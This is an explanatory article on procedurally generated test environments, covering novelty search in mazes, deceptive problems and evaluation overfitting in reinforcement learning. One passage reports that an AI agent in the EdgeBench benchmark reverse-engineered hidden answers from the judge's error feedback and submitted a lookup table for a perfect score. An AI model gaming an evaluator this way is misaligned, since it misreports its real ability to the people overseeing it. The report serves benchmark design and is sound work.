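# Procedurally generated test environments for learning algorithms

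## What a result on a few hand-designed mazes can show

A procedurally generated test environment is a simulated world, such as a maze or a video game level, that a computer program builds from random numbers and a few chosen settings. Researchers use these worlds to test learning algorithms. In the older approach, a research group draws two or three mazes by hand, runs its new algorithm and an established one in them, and publishes the comparison. Hand-drawn mazes take little work to make, and readers can quickly see what makes them hard. But an algorithm may do well in them because of something peculiar to those few mazes, and inspecting the mazes can't show whether it did. Researchers can check this by testing the algorithm in hundreds of generated mazes.

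*Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) reports an experiment with a simulated robot in two hand-designed mazes. An algorithm that ignored the goal reached it far more often than one that aimed for it. Several later studies of generated mazes started from this experiment.

### The maze task

The robot moves through a two-dimensional maze without a map. Six rangefinders each measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in one direction. Four more sensors indicate the rough direction of the goal. Each covers one slice of the robot's surroundings and switches on when the goal lies in that slice, even if walls block the way.

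A small neural network turns these ten readings into two outputs, one that steers the robot and one that drives it forwards or back. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of 250 networks, gives each a trial of 400 time steps from the same starting point, scores the trial, and breeds new networks from the high scorers with small random changes. The algorithm, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), begins with very simple networks and lets them grow. In this experiment, each offspring had a 10% chance of gaining a connection and a 0.5% chance of gaining a node. A robot solved the maze if it finished within five units of the goal. Each run started from a fresh random population and was limited to 250,000 trials.

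The obvious score is closeness to the goal. Lehman and Stanley defined this fitness function as

$$f = b - d$$

where *d* is the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the goal and *b* is a constant, here 300, that keeps the score positive. The distance takes no account of walls.

Lehman and Stanley (2011) warn in *Abandoning Objectives*, the longer journal account of the experiment, that "this task is not pathfinding". A route-planning program given the floor plan would easily solve either maze. Evolution here searches among networks, and the walls matter only by changing the sensor readings and where the robot ends up.

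### Deception

Suppose a cul-de-sac runs from the start towards the goal and stops at a wall 30 units short of it, while the open route first leads away from the goal. A network that drives up the cul-de-sac and stays against the wall scores 270. Another network takes the first bend of the open route, runs out of time 150 units from the goal, and scores 150. The second network is the more useful ancestor, but selection favours the first. Its descendants then lose points whenever they back out of the dead end, so the population settles there. The end of the cul-de-sac is a local optimum, which means it scores better than everything close to it but isn't the solution. A problem is deceptive when following the improving score leads away from the solution, as it does here.

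The word had a narrower meaning when David Goldberg introduced it in 1987. He was writing about genetic algorithms, which evolve strings of bits by recombining pieces of good ones. *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* (Forrest and Mitchell, 1993) explains the theory behind his use of the word. A pattern such as 1\*\*, where the star stands for either bit, covers every string that begins with 1. Any population contains many examples of a pattern with few fixed bits, so the algorithm gets a good estimate of that pattern's average score early on. It then combines the short patterns that scored well, called "building blocks", into longer ones. The method works as long as the building blocks are pieces of the best string.

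The short patterns that score best on average need not be part of the best solution. For example, suppose a string of three bits scores 8 points if it has no ones, 6 if it has one, 0 if it has two and 10 if it has three. The best string is 111, but strings that begin with 1 average 4 points and strings that begin with 0 average 5. The same holds at the other two positions. With two bits fixed, 11\* averages 5 and 00\* averages 7. The short patterns with the highest averages all match 000, which is therefore a false target. Goldberg calls a problem deceptive when combining its low-order building blocks (those with few fixed bits) does not lead to the best solution. *Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) later extended the idea to functions with several best strings, and observed that in a fully deceptive function with only one best string, the false target is always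 its exact complement, as 000 is of 111.

Lehman and Stanley knowingly use "deceptive" more loosely than Goldberg, calling a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm, guided by the objective, will not reach that objective in a reasonable time. Goldberg's definition concerns the scores and how the bits encode a solution, so in principle a mathematician can apply it without running an algorithm. In practice, the standard analysis needs the score of every possible string, which, as Forrest and Mitchell point out, is infeasible for most functions of interest. It also fits poorly with networks that grow as they evolve, whereas the looser definition applies to any task.

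If "deceptive" means that the usual algorithm fails, then saying that the algorithm failed because the maze is deceptive explains nothing. The explanation has to be the dead ends, and one must check separately that they are what stopped the robot. A maze can also look deceptive from its layout without being deceptive in this sense. The easier of the two mazes in the 2008 experiment has dead ends that bring the robot close to the goal, but the goal-directed algorithm solved it in every run.

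### Objective search and novelty search

Objective search is evolution that selects for closeness to the goal. Novelty search uses the same networks, mutations and population, but scores each network by how differently it behaves from earlier ones.

To make that precise, Lehman and Stanley had to decide what counts as behaviour, and they chose the robot's final position. Two robots stuck in the same corner behave alike, however differently their networks are wired. The novelty of a behaviour *x* is its mean distance to its *k* nearest neighbours:

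$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here μᵢ is the *i*-th nearest final position among the current population and an archive of past robots whose positions were unusual when they first appeared. The 2008 experiment used *k* = 15. A robot that ends in a crowded corner has fifteen neighbours very close to it and scores close to zero, while one that ends in a corridor no earlier robot has reached scores high, even if that corridor leads away from the goal. Once many robots have reached the end of the cul-de-sac, any other robot that ends there scores very low, which is how the method escapes the trap. The program uses the goal only to decide when to stop, by checking whether any robot has reached it.

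As a control, Lehman and Stanley also ran NEAT with random scores. They ran each method forty times in each maze.

| Networks selected for | Medium maze: runs that solved it | Hard maze: runs that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, novelty search and objective search differed only in speed. Novelty search took 18,274 trials on average, and objective search took 56,334. In the hard maze, where the robot must pass through regions of much lower fitness, objective search did no better than random selection. Novelty search, when it succeeded, took 35,109 trials on average.

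### What forty runs measure

The forty runs in the hard maze differ only in their randomly chosen starting networks, mutations and parents, so they show how much results vary by chance within that one maze. They are enough to establish that novelty search succeeds more often there than objective search. A standard 95% confidence interval puts the true success rate in that maze between about 87% and nearly 100% for novelty search, and between about 2% and 20% for objective search.

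More runs would also do nothing for a reader who wants to know about other mazes. Suppose a method's success rate varies from maze to maze with variance τ², and a researcher draws *M* mazes at random from the kind that matters and makes *R* runs in each. The average success rate over all those runs then has variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{v}{MR}$$

where *v*, the average variance of a single run's outcome within a maze, is at most ¼. With one maze and forty runs, the second term is already tiny. Going to four thousand runs would make it vanish and leave τ² exactly where it was. Worse, a single maze gives no estimate of τ² at all, so the researcher cannot even say how large the remaining uncertainty is. Forty runs spread over forty mazes would be far more informative about mazes in general than forty runs in one.

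Lehman and Stanley openly say that they designed the hard maze so that the fitness score would mislead. Such a maze can refute the claim that aiming at the goal is always the best way to reach it, because a single counterexample is enough, even one built for the purpose. Lehman and Stanley themselves warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better" than objective search. The result cannot show how often one method beats the other across mazes.

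Their follow-up shows how much a result can depend on the maze's design. They removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, so that the robot could wander into the empty space outside, and ran each method a hundred times. Novelty search succeeded in 5 runs and objective search in 2, a difference that is not statistically significant. With the same robot and algorithm, novelty search had succeeded in 39 of 40 runs in the original maze. Its success rate probably fell because a robot in the open can keep reaching new places without learning anything about corridors.

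The other checks in the same article varied the algorithm. Lehman and Stanley capped the archive at 250 behaviours, and novelty search solved the hard maze in all forty runs. They described behaviour by as many as 200 points along the robot's path instead of one, with no significant loss. They also blurred final positions onto grids of 24 different sizes, the coarsest with only four squares, and 956 of 960 runs still solved the maze within 500,000 trials. These more than a thousand further runs make a strong case that the result does not depend on minor details of the algorithm, but they all took place in the one enclosed maze, and the result changed only in the check that used a different maze.

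Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2018) found in *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* that earlier maze studies of novelty search and related algorithms had each used at most four hand-designed mazes, and argued that so few can represent only certain aspects of the task. The only exception they knew of was an experiment by Lehman and Stanley on 360 generated mazes. Researchers who keep adjusting an algorithm against the same few mazes also risk environment overfitting, in which the algorithm improves on those mazes while getting worse on the others it was meant for.

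### Three claims that sound alike

"Novelty search can solve mazes" is an ambiguous sentence, and people hear at least three things in it.

The most modest conclusion is that the algorithm solves this maze. The 2008 paper supports this with repeated runs in the same maze, using different random numbers each time.

A bolder claim is that the algorithm is general, meaning that it would succeed in many mazes if it started afresh in each. To test this, a researcher runs the algorithm on a large number of mazes, starting every run with a new random population, and reports how the success rate varies from maze to maze. The claim can be true even if each resulting network works only in its own maze.

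Another claim is that a network evolved in some mazes can drive the robot through a new one. This is generalisation of a trained agent, and testing it means freezing the network and running it in new mazes. The 2008 experiment contains no such test, and there is no particular reason to expect its winning networks to pass one, because selection acted only on behaviour in a single maze. A network had to respond suitably only to the sensor readings along its route through that maze, and a rule like "turn left when the right-hand wall comes close" can work in one floor plan and fail in another.

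Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the others. An algorithm can be general even if everything it produces is specialized. Conversely, a single training run might yield a network that copes with almost any maze, although the algorithm fails on most other attempts. Lehman and Stanley included a walking robot in *Abandoning Objectives* to answer the suspicion that novelty search merely suits mazes. Over fifty runs, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for objective search. This is evidence from one more environment that the algorithm is general, but it does not show whether any of those walkers could cope with a slope.

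### Generators and their settings

A generator is a program that uses random numbers and chosen settings to produce environments, or layouts of them called levels. The random sequence starts from a number called the seed. The same seed and settings give the same maze, so another laboratory can rebuild a test set from the settings and a short list of seeds.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses 360 mazes generated by recursive division. The generator starts with an empty rectangle and adds a horizontal or vertical wall at random, with one hole in it. It then does the same to the area on each side of the wall, and to the smaller areas that result, until it reaches a set number of subdivisions or one more wall would make the maze impassable. The hole in every wall keeps all open points reachable from one another.

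Each setting of the maze generator helps define the population of mazes that a result is about. The most obvious setting is the number of subdivisions, which Lehman and Stanley varied between 2 and 50. Gravina and colleagues, who used the same method for a different robot, kept it between 5 and 12. The width of the gaps and the minimum width of the corridors determine how precisely the robot must steer. Lehman and Stanley placed the start and goal at random, while Gravina and colleagues fixed them in opposite corners.

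Deceptiveness is harder to set as a parameter. A person can recognize a deceptive maze by the dead ends along the straight line from start to goal, but Gravina and colleagues note that a program cannot easily do this. A researcher who wants deceptive mazes from such a generator may have to produce many mazes and pick out the ones that qualify.

Settings that an experimenter leaves fixed can matter as much as the ones that are varied. In 1989 Tanese generated test functions for genetic algorithms in batches of 64, with a setting meant to control their difficulty and a known best answer for each. The genetic algorithm did badly on all of them, even those that should have been easy in theory, and simple hill climbing beat it. Forrest and Mitchell repeated part of the work on twenty functions, and their genetic algorithm never found the best answer. They traced much of the trouble to the length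 of the strings, which Tanese had fixed at 32 bits. Each function was a sum of 32 terms, and each term depended on eight bits, so every bit affected about eight terms. When Forrest and Mitchell lengthened the strings to 128 bits, the genetic algorithm found the best answer in 19 runs out of 20.

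## Reinforcement learning environments drawn from a distribution

Around the time of the first novelty search experiments, reinforcement learning researchers were worrying about the same weakness in their own tests. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent repeatedly observes its environment, chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward. By trial and error, it learns a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, that should bring in as much reward as possible.

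In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (2009), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues complained that many reinforcement learning results came from a few environments, and that researchers usually reported whichever version of their algorithm had scored best in each one. They proposed drawing test environments at random from a stated range. They developed the proposal in detail and tested it in an experiment in their 2011 paper, *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*.

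### A learner with nothing to learn

In Mountain Car, one of the oldest test problems in reinforcement learning, a car starts in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight out. It has to rock back and forth to gain speed, and it receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the top. Researchers have long known the best policy. Whiteson and colleagues imagine a "learning algorithm" that starts with this policy and never changes it. No algorithm could beat it in Mountain Car, because any real learner needs steps to find the policy. By the usual test it would be an excellent reinforcement learning method, yet it cannot learn anything and would fail in almost any other environment.

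Nobody would publish that algorithm, but designers routinely put smaller amounts of knowledge into their algorithms when they choose a learning rate, a way of representing the state, a first guess at how good each state is, and an amount of exploration. The Mountain Car score rises whether such a choice helps in many environments or only in Mountain Car.

Unlimited access to a simulator makes this much easier. In supervised learning, the designer has a limited, fixed set of labelled examples and can't be sure what the next data will look like, so the safest course is to build something that copes with all the likely possibilities. In reinforcement learning, the designer usually has the same simulator that the test will use, and can run it as often and with as many settings as they like, until little about the test is uncertain.

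Fitting an algorithm to one environment also does greater harm in reinforcement learning, according to the 2009 paper. Most of these algorithms are supposed to collect reward while they learn, so they have to explore an unfamiliar environment without losing too much reward. An algorithm fitted in advance doesn't have to do that exploration. To use it elsewhere, someone must refit it by trying out settings, including bad ones, and those trials can be expensive on a physical machine.

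Whiteson and colleagues model the designer as someone who wants only the best score. They expect most bias to be unintentional, but reason that if a test can withstand a selfish designer, an honest one no longer has to worry about their own biases.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, later measured the effect of using one hyperparameter setting across environments instead of tuning for each. They tested four algorithms both ways in six small classic environments and scored each result from 0 to 1 by the share of all results in that environment that it beat. Scores fell substantially with the common setting, in some cases by almost 0.4. One algorithm that had looked reliable when tuned separately did worse than random actions in two of the six environments with the common setting.

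### Fitting and overfitting

Data overfitting occurs when a learned function, such as a policy, fits its training data but does worse on new data from the same environment. Whiteson and colleagues considered this a minor concern in reinforcement learning because an agent generates new data whenever it acts. Their argument holds for an agent evaluated while it learns, but it is weaker for one that trains on a fixed set of game levels and is then tested on new ones.

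In environment overfitting, the learning algorithm itself fits a particular environment too closely. Detecting this requires testing the algorithm in other environments, because it does learn well in the original one and fresh data from there cannot reveal the problem.

Which other environments an algorithm should handle depends on the target distribution, the range of environments to which the test results are meant to generalize. Whiteson and colleagues use "fitting" for customizing an algorithm to the target distribution at the expense of everything outside it, and consider this always desirable. Overfitting means customizing it to the test at the expense of the target distribution, and is always undesirable. A helicopter controller that works in every wind it will meet, and in nothing else, is well fitted, while one that works only in the single wind its designer simulated is overfitted.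 The same program could be well fitted for one customer and overfitted for another with different weather, so a charge of overfitting means little unless the target distribution is specified.

The target distribution can be narrow, but Whiteson and colleagues argue that it must normally contain more than one environment for learning to be useful. With a single, fully known environment, a planning program could compute the best policy. This holds even if the environment includes chance events, because once a designer knows the odds of each outcome, more data will not help predict the next one.

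### Generalized environments

A generalized environment is a set of environments together with a probability distribution over it:

$$G = \langle \Theta, \mu \rangle$$

Θ is the set, and μ determines how likely the evaluator is to draw each member. Each member θ is a Markov decision process, a full specification of the possible states and actions, the chances of each outcome, and the rewards. For every trial the evaluator draws a new θ, and the agent has to learn in it from scratch without knowing which one it is. If $S_x$ is the score of agent *x*, the quantity to estimate is its average over the whole distribution:

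$$E[S_x] = E_{\theta \sim \mu}\big[E[S_x \mid \theta]\big]$$

The idea came out of the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition, which Whiteson and colleagues helped to organize. They wanted entrants to submit programs that learn, but a program with a hard-coded solution could win on a fixed task. In the competition's helicopter task, the agent had to hover as close as possible to a fixed point, and each trial had a different wind, which the agent was not told. Even an entrant who knew everything about the simulator and the range of winds could not know the wind in a given trial, so the program had to adapt while flying.

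A generalized environment *G* also specifies which environments count towards a score and how heavily, so readers don't have to guess how widely the result applies, as they do with a score on Mountain Car alone. They can then object that the winds are too gentle or that some other condition should vary too. If algorithms come close to the best possible score, the 2009 paper recommends enlarging Θ.

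### Open, secret and meta-generalized tests

*G* is public in what Whiteson and colleagues call the open procedure. The designer can tune on as many environments drawn from it as they want. The evaluator then tests the finished agent on new draws. Testing on new draws protects against data overfitting, because every trial produces new data, and against environment overfitting, because nobody knows in advance which environments the evaluator will draw. Anyone can repeat the test years later, so the open procedure is well suited to tracking a field's progress.

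Its weakness is that *G* may be wrong. An engineer may have only a rough idea of typical winds, and a designer who knows *G* can exploit its errors. The algorithm then does well on *G* and badly on the real range of conditions. Whiteson and colleagues call this "uncertainty overfitting".

The secret procedure is meant to prevent it. The designer receives a fixed set of sample environments for tuning but never sees *G*, and the evaluator tests on other environments from the same source. An algorithm tuned too closely to the samples will do badly, so the designer must prepare for every distribution that could plausibly have produced them. Nobody has to write *G* down if someone can supply enough environments. But a trusted third party has to run the test and guard the secret. This is feasible in a competition (the later Procgen competition kept some of its games hidden from entrants) but hardly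 feasible for comparing algorithms over many years.

Scores can also reveal what an evaluator keeps hidden. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents work for long periods on tasks with feedback from an automatic judge, reports several examples found during its development. In a task about the flow of fluid behind a cylinder, one agent made more than 400 submissions, treated the returned errors as equations, and solved them for the hidden answers. It then submitted a lookup table and scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165. In a control task, one run scored 301.5 on the judge's single seed but averaged about 12 over 100 other attempts. Because of cases like this, *EdgeBench* tests control tasks on several hidden seeds. The fluid-flow task shows that an evaluator must also limit how often a designer receives feedback and how detailed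 that feedback is.

The meta-generalized procedure removes the need for secrecy by adding another level of random sampling. The evaluator defines a distribution over generalized environments, draws one, and tests the agent on a series of environments from it before drawing the next. For the helicopter, the evaluator could draw a climate and then several days with winds typical of that climate. The agent can learn from the first few days what sort of wind to expect on later ones, which would be impossible if the evaluator drew each day independently from a mix of all the climates.

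This procedure guards against uncertainty overfitting even if everything in it is public, as long as the range of climates is about right. The original difficulty therefore remains, but one level up. The procedure may also require too many trials, in which case Whiteson and colleagues recommend the secret procedure.

### Scores on different scales

Averaging an agent's scores across a hundred environments can be badly misleading if the environments use different scales. Whiteson and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of temperatures, the first −32 °C and 130 °F, the second −10 °C and 100 °F. The bare numbers average 49 and 45, so the first pair looks warmer. With everything in Celsius, the averages are about 11 and 14, so the second pair is warmer.

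Rewards have the same problem, because their scale is usually arbitrary. Multiplying every reward in an environment by ten doesn't change how policies rank in that environment. Suppose agent *x* needs 100 steps in Mountain Car and 60 in a second task, and agent *y* needs 110 and 40. If both tasks give −1 per step, *y* has the better average reward, −75 against −80. If Mountain Car gave −10 per step instead, *x* would have the better average, −530 against −570.

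A sign test avoids the problem. The researcher runs both agents in the same environments and counts how often *x* outscores *y*, which is evidence about whether

$$P(S_x > S_y) > 0.5$$

If the agents were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning in any environment. Out of 100 environments, 59 wins are enough to reject that assumption at the usual 5% level in a one-sided test. The test compares scores only within the same environment, so differences in scale between environments don't matter. But it also ignores the size of each win, so an agent that finishes one step sooner in 60 environments and never finishes in the other 40 comes out ahead.

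A sign test compares two agents at a time, and with more than two agents the results can form a cycle. Suppose three agents rank *x*, *y*, *z* in one environment, *y*, *z*, *x* in another, and *z*, *x*, *y* in a third. Then *x* beats *y* in two of the three environments, *y* beats *z* in two, and *z* beats *x* in two. Copeland's method, from voting theory, treats each environment as a voter and each agent as a candidate, and ranks the agents by their head-to-head wins minus losses. In this example, all three agents tie.

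Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), including Brian Tanner, who also co-wrote the 2009 and 2011 papers, examined several such voting rules in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*. Copeland's method picks any agent that beats every other head to head. But its ranking can change when near-copies of an agent are added, and an agent that wins on each of two groups of environments may not win when the groups are pooled. Lanctot and colleagues prefer a rule called maximal lotteries, which avoids both faults but returns probabilities over the agents, so it doesn't always produce a single winner.

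Another option is to convert all scores to a common scale before averaging. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a long guide to running experiments, give the simplest formula:

$$\frac{G_t - G^-}{G^* - G^-}$$

Here $G_t$ is the total reward the agent obtained, $G^*$ is the highest expected total of any policy in that environment, and $G^-$ is the lowest. This keeps the size of each win, but nobody knows $G^*$ for most non-trivial environments. Researchers often divide by the score of a standard algorithm instead. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, warn that the choice of standard algorithm can favour one competitor over another.

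Whiteson and colleagues recommend plain averages when the environments are similar and the distribution reflects a real uncertainty, such as the wind. They recommend pairwise comparison when the environments differ in kind.

### The tile-coding experiment

Whiteson and colleagues wanted to show what a generalized environment can reveal, so they needed an algorithm whose advantage would not show up in a single environment. They chose a variant of tile coding, a way of storing what an agent has learned about continuous quantities such as position and speed. Tile coding lays several overlapping grids over the range of possible values and learns one number for each tile. To estimate the value of a situation, it adds up the numbers for the tiles that contain that situation. In the simple version, the designer has to know the range beforehand. If the grids cover too large a range, most tiles cover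 values that never occur, and the rest are too coarse.

The adaptive version spreads the same number of tiles over the range of values seen so far. When a value falls outside that range, it stretches the grids and moves each old tile's number to the new tile that contains the old tile's centre. If several old tiles map to the same new tile, it averages their numbers. This doesn't help in ordinary Mountain Car, because the designer can look up the range.

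The researchers therefore built generalized versions of Mountain Car and two other classic problems, Acrobot and Puddle World. For each environment, they randomly chose how much noise to add to the effects of actions, and chose with equal probability between a fixed starting state and random ones. They also passed the agent's observations through a random series of transformations that stretched, shifted, inverted or bent them, so the range of observed values varied enormously between environments.

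The experiment compared three families of agents, all using the same learning algorithm. The adaptive family received no information about the ranges. The baseline family used fixed grids wide enough for every environment in the experiment. The "cheater" family received the exact range for each environment. Each family was tuned over 3,024 configurations, which combined seven learning rates, nine values of a parameter that spreads credit for a reward back over earlier steps, four numbers of grids, four resolutions and three ways of dividing up the variables. Each configuration ran once, for 70,000 steps, in each of 25 tuning environments.

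The configuration with the highest average reward per completed episode then ran once in each of 100 new environments. The new environments matter because the best of 3,024 configurations was probably somewhat lucky in the 25 environments used to select it.

The adaptive agents did much better than the baseline agents in all three generalized environments, both on average and by the sign test. They roughly matched the cheater and showed no reliable difference from it on the sign test, but this doesn't establish that they are equal. If the cheater really won in 55% of environments, a one-sided sign test on 100 environments would detect it only about one time in four.

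Copeland's method and the average chose the same adaptive agent from among the configurations in Mountain Car and Acrobot. In Puddle World they chose different ones, but the difference in performance was not significant. When the researchers pooled all three problems into one "union" environment, the adaptive agent with the highest average score was significantly worse, in pairwise comparison, than the one Copeland's method selected. This is probably because Mountain Car scores ran to thousands below zero and Puddle World scores only to tens, so the average mostly reflected Mountain Car. The test slightly favored Copeland's method, which also selects by pairwise comparison. The result therefore shows that the two ways of combining scores can disagree sharply, but the reason to distrust the average is that the scales are arbitrary.

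Whiteson and colleagues say that the set-up is artificial and that they designed the distribution to favour the adaptive method. Nobody had found that real observations vary in this way. The experiment shows that testing on many environments can detect the benefit of adapting, but it is not evidence that anyone needs adaptive tile coding. Lehman and Stanley had likewise built their hard maze to mislead objective search. Someone who writes a generator can decide in advance which method will win, just as someone who draws a maze can, but a published distribution lets readers see how they did it.

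### The case for specialized methods

Some researchers think the field already puts too much emphasis on generality. Terran Lane and William Smart, whom Whiteson and colleagues quote, wrote that the standard mathematical framework of reinforcement learning is "so general as to be nearly useless" in many practical cases. The "no free lunch" theorems lend this view some support by showing that, under certain assumptions, an algorithm can do better on some problems only by doing worse on others. An engineer who controls one kind of elevator may reasonably want a method designed for elevators.

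Whiteson and colleagues answer that a generalized environment can be as narrow as researchers want. A group working on elevators can define a distribution over elevators, develop a method that exploits everything those elevators have in common, and widen the distribution later. Lane and Smart wanted to split reinforcement learning into sub-disciplines that each study an important special case, and a generalized environment would define each case exactly.

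A target distribution of environments is hard to define, even for very narrow cases. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compares two popular versions of a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. In one version, the algorithm SAC learned to hop, and two others, MBPO and ALM, did as well or better. In the other, SAC struggled, and MBPO and ALM earned no reward. The second version's robot has an extra joint, its rewards follow a different formula, and an attempt continues after the robot falls. Voelcker and colleagues also tested the first version without the rule that ends an attempt after a fall. Only MBPO had difficulty, so that rule does not explain most of the gap. Evidently "one-legged hopping robots" is too vague to serve as a target distribution, although researchers have long treated either version as a fair sample of it.

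### Current advice on experiments

The problem that the 2009 paper described has persisted. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022), which uses Whiteson and colleagues' definition of environment overfitting, found that many papers on teams of learning agents still used a single environment.

In their guide, Patterson and colleagues list environment overfitting as a common error and suggest treating environments like examples in supervised learning. A researcher with ten environments would choose the algorithm's settings on nine, test on the tenth, repeat this with each environment left out in turn, and average the ten results. This would estimate how well the chosen settings carry over to an environment they weren't tuned on, but as far as Patterson and colleagues know, no one has done it.

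However, they are wary of random environments. The same list of errors includes "using random problems", because such problems tend not to resemble the ones people care about. Randomizing the starting state, one of the three variations in the 2011 experiment, is also on the list if done without a good reason. They also deny that more environments are always better, and want researchers to have a reason for each one they add. These objections are consistent with the case for generalized environments, which also depends on a justifiable distribution, but they mean that a generator needs as much justification as a hand-designed maze.

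The benchmark by Patterson and colleagues is simpler and requires each algorithm to use one setting in every environment. The researcher runs every setting a few times in each environment, puts the scores on a common scale, picks the setting with the best average, and runs it many more times. In simulated experiments with three runs per setting, conventional tuning ranked four algorithms wrongly 47% of the time in Acrobot, and with thirty runs it was still wrong 22% of the time. The single-setting method, with three tuning runs, found the right overall order in all 10,000 simulated experiments. None of the five algorithms they tested did well by this standard.

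They also chose the setting using two of the six environments and tested it on all six. The rankings varied widely depending on which pair they used. Rankings in a secret test could likewise depend on which sample environments designers receive, if they receive only a few.

Jordan and colleagues doubt that most groups have enough compute for rigorous comparisons. When they compared eight algorithms on fourteen equally weighted classic environments, they needed at least 100 runs of each algorithm in each environment before the usual confidence intervals were reliable. Many highly cited papers used five or fewer. They recommend more experiments that investigate why an algorithm works, which can be informative with little compute.

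Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, advises researchers to tune on one set of games, evaluate on another, and report results for each game. He compared two algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, on different selections of Atari games, and their ranking changed with the selection. He also prefers environments that reinforcement learning researchers did not make. Professional designers made the Atari games for people to enjoy, not to suit an algorithm. Most generators do not meet this criterion, and the researchers who ran the 2011 experiment said that theirs did not.

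Generators offer a kind of control that Atari cannot. *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that researchers often cannot change one property of an existing environment at a time, and so cannot tell which property made an algorithm fail. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) choose a policy first and then generate families of noisy control problems for which that policy is provably the best. Researchers then know the best possible score for every generated problem and can measure how far an algorithm falls short of it.

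## Novelty search on 360 random mazes

In 2011, Lehman and Stanley ran novelty search and objective search in 360 generated mazes to see how the two methods compare as mazes get harder. Novelty search had easily won in their hard maze of 2008, but they had built that maze to mislead objective search. They expected objective search to fall behind in harder mazes because the straight-line distance to the goal would become a worse guide. They also warned that novelty search might fail to find one specific goal in a complex maze, because nothing in the method steers towards it.

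### Building a maze by recursive division

Their generator, recursive division, keeps cutting areas in two with walls that have one hole each. A grid with four columns (A to D) and four rows (1 to 4, from the top) is big enough to show the steps:

1. The first wall runs from top to bottom between columns B and C, with a hole in row 3. This leaves two areas, each two squares wide and four high.
2. In the left-hand area, a wall runs across between rows 2 and 3, with a hole in column A.
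3. In the right-hand area, a wall runs across between rows 1 and 2, with a hole in column D.

The generator decides at random which way each wall runs, where it goes and where its hole is. If the limit is three subdivisions, it stops here with four rooms, and then picks a start (S) and a goal (G) at random:

```
+---+---+---+---+
|       | G     |
|       +---+   |
|     S |       |
|   +---+       |
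|               |
|       +       |
|       |       |
+---+---+---+---+
```

With a higher limit, the algorithm would keep dividing areas until each was a corridor one square wide. It would have to stop there because a wall across such a corridor would be only one square long, so a gap would remove the whole wall, and without a gap the wall would block the corridor.

Every open square can be reached from every other in the empty rectangle, and this stays true as walls are added. Each new wall splits an empty rectangle into two smaller ones but has a hole in it, so any route the wall interrupts can detour through the hole. This works for any number of walls, as long as no later wall blocks an earlier hole. That can't happen in this grid, because walls run between squares and each hole is a full square wide. In a version where the walls themselves fill squares, a new wall can end right in front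 of an old hole and block it.

Each wall has only one hole, so only one route between any two rooms avoids doubling back. Three walls make four rooms joined by three holes, and 50 walls make 51 rooms joined by 50 holes. A robot that goes through a wrong hole has to come back through the same one.

Even this tiny maze contains a trap for objective search. The shortest route from S to G takes eight moves, down the left side, across row 3 and up around the wall on the right. A robot that instead takes one step up from S ends one square from the goal, with a wall in between. No square on the eight-move route is closer than that until the robot reaches the goal itself, so selection by distance gives no credit for getting most of the way. Novelty search would reward a robot for stopping at any of those squares while few others had stopped there. (In a maze this small, lucky mutations would soon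 find the route anyway.)

According to O'Reilly's *Recursive Division*, people can usually spot the solution to such mazes easily from the "bottlenecks", the passages that all travel between two regions must go through. The robot can't spot the solution this way because it never sees the floor plan.

Other generators produce different mazes. One common kind carves a passage at random until it gets stuck, then backs up and carves another, which gives long corridors with few branches. Generators based on Kruskal's or Prim's algorithm, two standard ways of joining the points of a network, give many short dead ends. Wilson's algorithm draws every possible maze on the grid with equal probability. The term "random maze" is therefore vague without the name of the generator, and the 360 mazes are a sample only of those that recursive division produces.

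The 360 mazes also all have a closed outer wall, because recursive division never opens it. Novelty search nearly always failed in the hard maze when two outer walls were removed. How common that failure would be in other kinds of mazes can't be estimated from these 360, or from a thousand more made by the same generator.

### Robots controlled by evolved programs

The robots are simpler than those of 2008. They move from square to square on a grid, and a small program controls each one instead of a neural network. Breeding programs in this way is called genetic programming. Evolution assembles each program from six instructions:

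- *Left*, *Right* and *Move* turn the robot or take it forward one square.
- *IfWallAhead* chooses between two instructions according to whether there is a wall directly in front.
- *IfGoalAhead* does the same according to whether the goal lies within a 90-degree cone in front of the robot, even if walls are in the way.
- *Prog2* carries out two instructions in order.

The instructions can nest inside one another. For example, a robot with the program *IfWallAhead*, with *Left* and *Move* inside it, drives straight until it meets a wall, then turns left. The robot repeats its program for 200 time steps and succeeds if it reaches the goal in that time.

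Lehman and Stanley again compared novelty search, objective search and random selection. As in 2008, they used the robot's final position to score both novelty and closeness to the goal. They used populations of 500 programs and tried limits of 200, 400 and 600 generations, which allow about 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 trials per run.

For each maze, the generator drew a limit of between 2 and 50 subdivisions. The researchers then selected mazes by the length of the shortest route from start to goal, taking four for each of 90 lengths between 10 and 100, or 360 in total. They ran each method ten times in every maze, for 3,600 runs per method and 10,800 in all. At the longest run limit, these could require more than three billion robot trials, which is feasible only because a trial on a grid takes little computing.

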